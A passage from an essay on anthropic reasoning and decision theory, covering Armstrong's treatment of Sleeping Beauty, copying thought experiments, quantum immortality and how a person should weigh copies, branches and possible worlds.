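These instincts conflict. Suppose that everyone who wakes after the draw can give up one bar now and get two if they have won. With Yudkowsky's odds, Armstrong would want his future selves to refuse, since accepting is worth −1 + 2/1,000,000,000, or almost −1. But on waking, each of them would be 99.9 per cent confident of having won. The trade would then be worth 0.999 × 2 − 1 = 0.998, so they would all accept. Before the draw, he would give up nearly a whole bar to prevent anyone from making him the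 offer. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were "terminally wrong". One reader was less worried and compared the case to amnesia. Someone who knows she is about to forget an important fact may also give something up to avoid making a decision later, even though what she wants stays the same.

An updateless agent avoids the conflict by choosing one policy before the draw and keeping to it. If she cares about the average copy, she refuses the trade both before and after waking. If she adds up what all the copies gain, accepting is worth about

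10⁻⁹ × 10¹² × (2 − 1) − 1 = 999,

and she accepts both before and after. She never has to work out how likely she is to be a winner, only whether a trillion winners matter more than one.

### Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong (2017) applied this approach to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

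"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because she can't tell the three possible awakenings apart, and only one follows heads.

Armstrong didn't take sides. Instead, he supposed that each time she wakes, Beauty can buy a coupon for x pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so after tails she will buy twice or not at all. On Sunday she can work out which prices she would want to accept. If she adds up the gains from all her awakenings, buying is worth

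1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive if x is less than 2/3. If she takes the average gain per awakening, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

which is positive if x is less than 1/2.

Both calculations give the coin even odds, and the prices differ only because she values her awakenings differently in each. Her price also isn't enough to tell whether she is a halfer or a thirder. A thirder who ignores her other awakening values the coupon at 2/3, and so does a halfer who adds up the gains from both awakenings because her other self will make the same choice. A commenter on *On the Anthropic Trilemma*, Katja Grace's 2011 reply to Yudkowsky, argues that people's beliefs about their location mean little apart from decisions, since they could believe anything that never affected what they did.

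Oddly, if Beauty averages over other people as well as her own awakenings, the coupon is worth more to her when there are more people. Its value rises from 50p with nobody else to about 64p with eight others, and approaches 67p as the population grows. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for halfers, whose probabilities depend on which observers they include.

Selfish agents raise the question of identity directly. In another version, nobody exists beforehand, and a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. Both want money for themselves. They are like two nationalists from different countries who each say "my country, right or wrong" and want different things. Beauty cares only about herself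 when both exist. But does she regard Snow White as herself in the case where only Snow White exists? Suppose that any buyer pays x for the coupon:

| | Probability | Only Beauty's body is her | A lone Snow White is also her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, only Beauty exists** | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| **Heads, only Snow White exists** | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| **Tails, both exist** | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Weighted total** | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |

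Beauty should buy at any price below 2/3 if she identifies with her body, but only below 1/2 if she identifies with any lone person who has her mind. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept. He thinks we should start from an agent's preferences and infer from them a useful notion of identity, which may differ between agents.

This approach turns questions about where one is into questions about values, but doesn't answer them. Dai gave an example in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you make as many copies of yourself as possible, none of whom will be tortured, so that you have less reason to expect the pain? People who care about what they will experience need an answer, and updateless decision theory doesn't give one. Twelve years later, Dai knew of no significant progress.

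Some readers thought that such questions must have correct answers, since anyone who was copied many times would observe results with some definite frequency. Dai replied with a game. In each round, a machine makes two copies of a person called A, and all three guess whether they are A. Each correct guess wins a cake, and only A goes on to the next round. After a hundred rounds, the remaining player remembers having been A every time. But if all three had guessed "not A" in each round, they would have won two cakes per round instead of one. The reader who had raised the point objected that it was cheating to remove people from the game and count only the memories of those who remained.

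### Quantum immortality

Ignoring those who die also leads to the idea of quantum immortality. The physicist Euan Squires described a thought experiment in which a quantum measurement determines whether a device kills a person instantly or leaves her unharmed. On the many-worlds interpretation, she survives in one branch and dies in the other, so if there is no afterlife, survival is the only result she can observe. Tegmark accepts that she should expect to survive, but Wallace, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Papineau disagree.

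*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that rejecting quantum immortality is tenable but has serious drawbacks, at least for people who believe in the quantum state of the universe and not much else. It discusses whether a survivor has evidence for the many-worlds interpretation and whether anyone should expect beforehand to survive.

Papineau thinks that survival is no evidence for many worlds. The theory guarantees that somebody survives, but the survivor has learned that she in particular survived, which is no more likely on many worlds than on any other theory. The philosopher Roger White argued similarly about the physical constants, which seem to permit life only within narrow ranges. The existence of many universes would make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* maintains that Papineau's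 argument works if and only if White's does. Anyone who accepts Papineau's argument must therefore give up using many universes to explain why the constants permit life, although Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all shown sympathy for such explanations.

The paper also identifies a drawback concerning identity. On Parfit's view, once the experiment is over, the only person left learns nothing from "I am the survivor" except that the survivor is the survivor. She could learn more only if there had been two people all along, exactly alike until the measurement, and she had been the one who was going to live. Lewis described division this way, but this description requires a fact about who she is beyond all the physical and psychological facts, and Carroll rejects such facts.

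Papineau could reply that the survivor existed before the experiment, whereas we learned of our universe only after its constants had turned out well. The paper answers that this again treats her as someone who might not have turned out to be the survivor, which assumes Lewis's account. Another reply is that a person usually has a little time between the branching and the death to wonder which branch she is in. The paper sets this aside by considering deaths without warning, such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of different physics spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Most real dangers do leave such an interval, so the argument says little about them.

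It may also be possible to defend Papineau's conclusion without appealing to hidden facts about who anyone is. Suppose that before the experiment the person chooses how a survivor should bet on the many-worlds interpretation. If that interpretation is true, the survivor has a branch weight of, say, 0.01. If there is only one world, there is a 0.01 chance of a survivor. Someone who gives a branch weight of 0.01 the same importance in her decisions as a 0.01 chance, as Greaves recommends, will want the survivor to bet at the same odds as before the experiment. An immortalist, however, would refuse to weigh the branches this way.

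Carroll thinks someone who will die in one branch should dread that branch beforehand, since many people find the prospect of oblivion upsetting in itself. He adds that people in different branches are different people after the split, so the good luck of one doesn't compensate another. Papineau argues that a rational person takes every future branch into account, including those she isn't in, just as people worry about what will happen to their gardens after they die.

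*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that an immortalist can care about gardens and grieving relatives too. Her claim concerns only the value she gets from her own experiences. To assess that value, she asks what her living successors will experience, so branches without successors are irrelevant.

The disagreement comes down to one step in a calculation. Suppose that being alive is worth 100 to her and being dead 0, and that anyone who survives the experiment gets a prize worth 1. The two branches have equal weights. If she counts both, taking part is worth

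1/2 × 101 + 1/2 × 0 = 50.5,

while staying out is worth 100, so she should stay out. An immortalist leaves out the branch where she is dead and divides by the remaining weight, which gives (1/2 × 101) ÷ 1/2 = 101, and she would take part.

The paper argues that the Deutsch-Wallace proof can't rule out this division, because the proof begins only after someone has decided which outcomes have a value. That seems right. But nothing requires the division either, and a person who wants to go on living has good reason to count not doing so as a loss. The same problem arose for Armstrong's instinct about average copies. A reader told him that this view made it best to die in every branch where he lost the lottery. Armstrong replied that this depended on the value he gave to worlds with no copies of him.

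The paper tells a story about a new kind of fusion reactor to show that people could live with the immortalist view. After the reactors have run for over twenty years, physicists discover that such a reactor should cause vacuum decay within minutes. Society concludes that the many-worlds interpretation is true and that the reactors are constantly destroying people in other branches. Many people are terrified at first, but over the years they stop expecting to die. The paper takes this as a reason to prefer the immortalist view, because there may be no fact about what people should expect, and they would settle into not expecting to die.

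This is a weak reason, because only survivors have time to settle into anything. Almost all the branches with reactors, counted by weight, contain nobody. The survivors' opinions resemble the memories of the last player in Dai's game. The paper considers the objection that these people are freak observers, and replies that they aren't making a mistake if there is no fact about what to expect. Even so, anyone deciding whether to build the reactors could reasonably prefer branches with people in them.

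### Immortality in all possible worlds

If all possible worlds are real, a similar argument works without quantum mechanics. Whatever kills Hannah, there is a world in which a being with all her memories goes on living, perhaps through an absurd coincidence. On Lewis's view, this being is somebody else, and Hannah is dead. But if a person is only a pattern, Hannah survives every accident in some world.

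Under caring weights, she still has a reason to look after herself. Suppose a treatment would save her life in a world with ordinary laws. Without it, the simplest world in which anyone with her memories survives takes 50 more bits to describe. If the ordinary world has a weight of 1, the other has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. If survival is worth 100, the survivor in the strange world contributes about 10⁻¹³ to her total with or without the treatment, and the treatment adds 100, so she should have it. The treatment would seem pointless only if she ignored the worlds in which she dies and divided by the total weight of the rest, and she has even less reason to do that here than in the quantum case. She can care about a world without being alive in it, as B's hope for the creatures in the Game of Life shows.

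### Weighing successors as well as worlds

Weights over worlds are enough to guide a self-interested person's choices only if each world contains at most one being who could be her, and it is clear whether that being is her. Otherwise she also has to decide which beings count as her and how to combine their interests. In Sleeping Beauty, heads and tails each have a weight of 1/2 throughout, but these weights alone don't determine whether Beauty should pay 60p for the coupon.

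Beauty could make both choices at once by putting weights on observers at particular moments instead of on whole worlds, as UDASSA does with degrees of reality. If she gives the heads awakening a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4, the coupon is worth up to 50p. If all three get 1/2, it is worth up to 67p. But she still has to choose between 1/4 and 1/2 for each tails awakening, and the simplicity of the two worlds doesn't determine which is right.

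Repeated copying leaves even more room for choice. Suppose a machine copies the same woman 99 times in a row. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* argues that she has an even chance of still being the original after each step, so her chance after the last one is 1/2⁹⁹, practically zero. A commenter objected to multiplying the chances this way and would expect an even chance of her being told, after the last step, that she was a copy. Counting all 100 people equally gives the original a chance of 1/100. If these numbers are shares of her concern instead of chances, she would care almost nothing about what happens to the original under the first rule, and as much about the original as about any copy under the last.

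In quantum mechanics, branch weights provide a natural way to divide concern, if one accepts that they should guide it. There are no such weights for dividing concern among copies within a single branch, or within a possible world without branches. Even if Garrabrant knew exactly how much he cares about a world that contains two of him, he would still have to decide whether it is twice as bad for both to have a toothache as for one.
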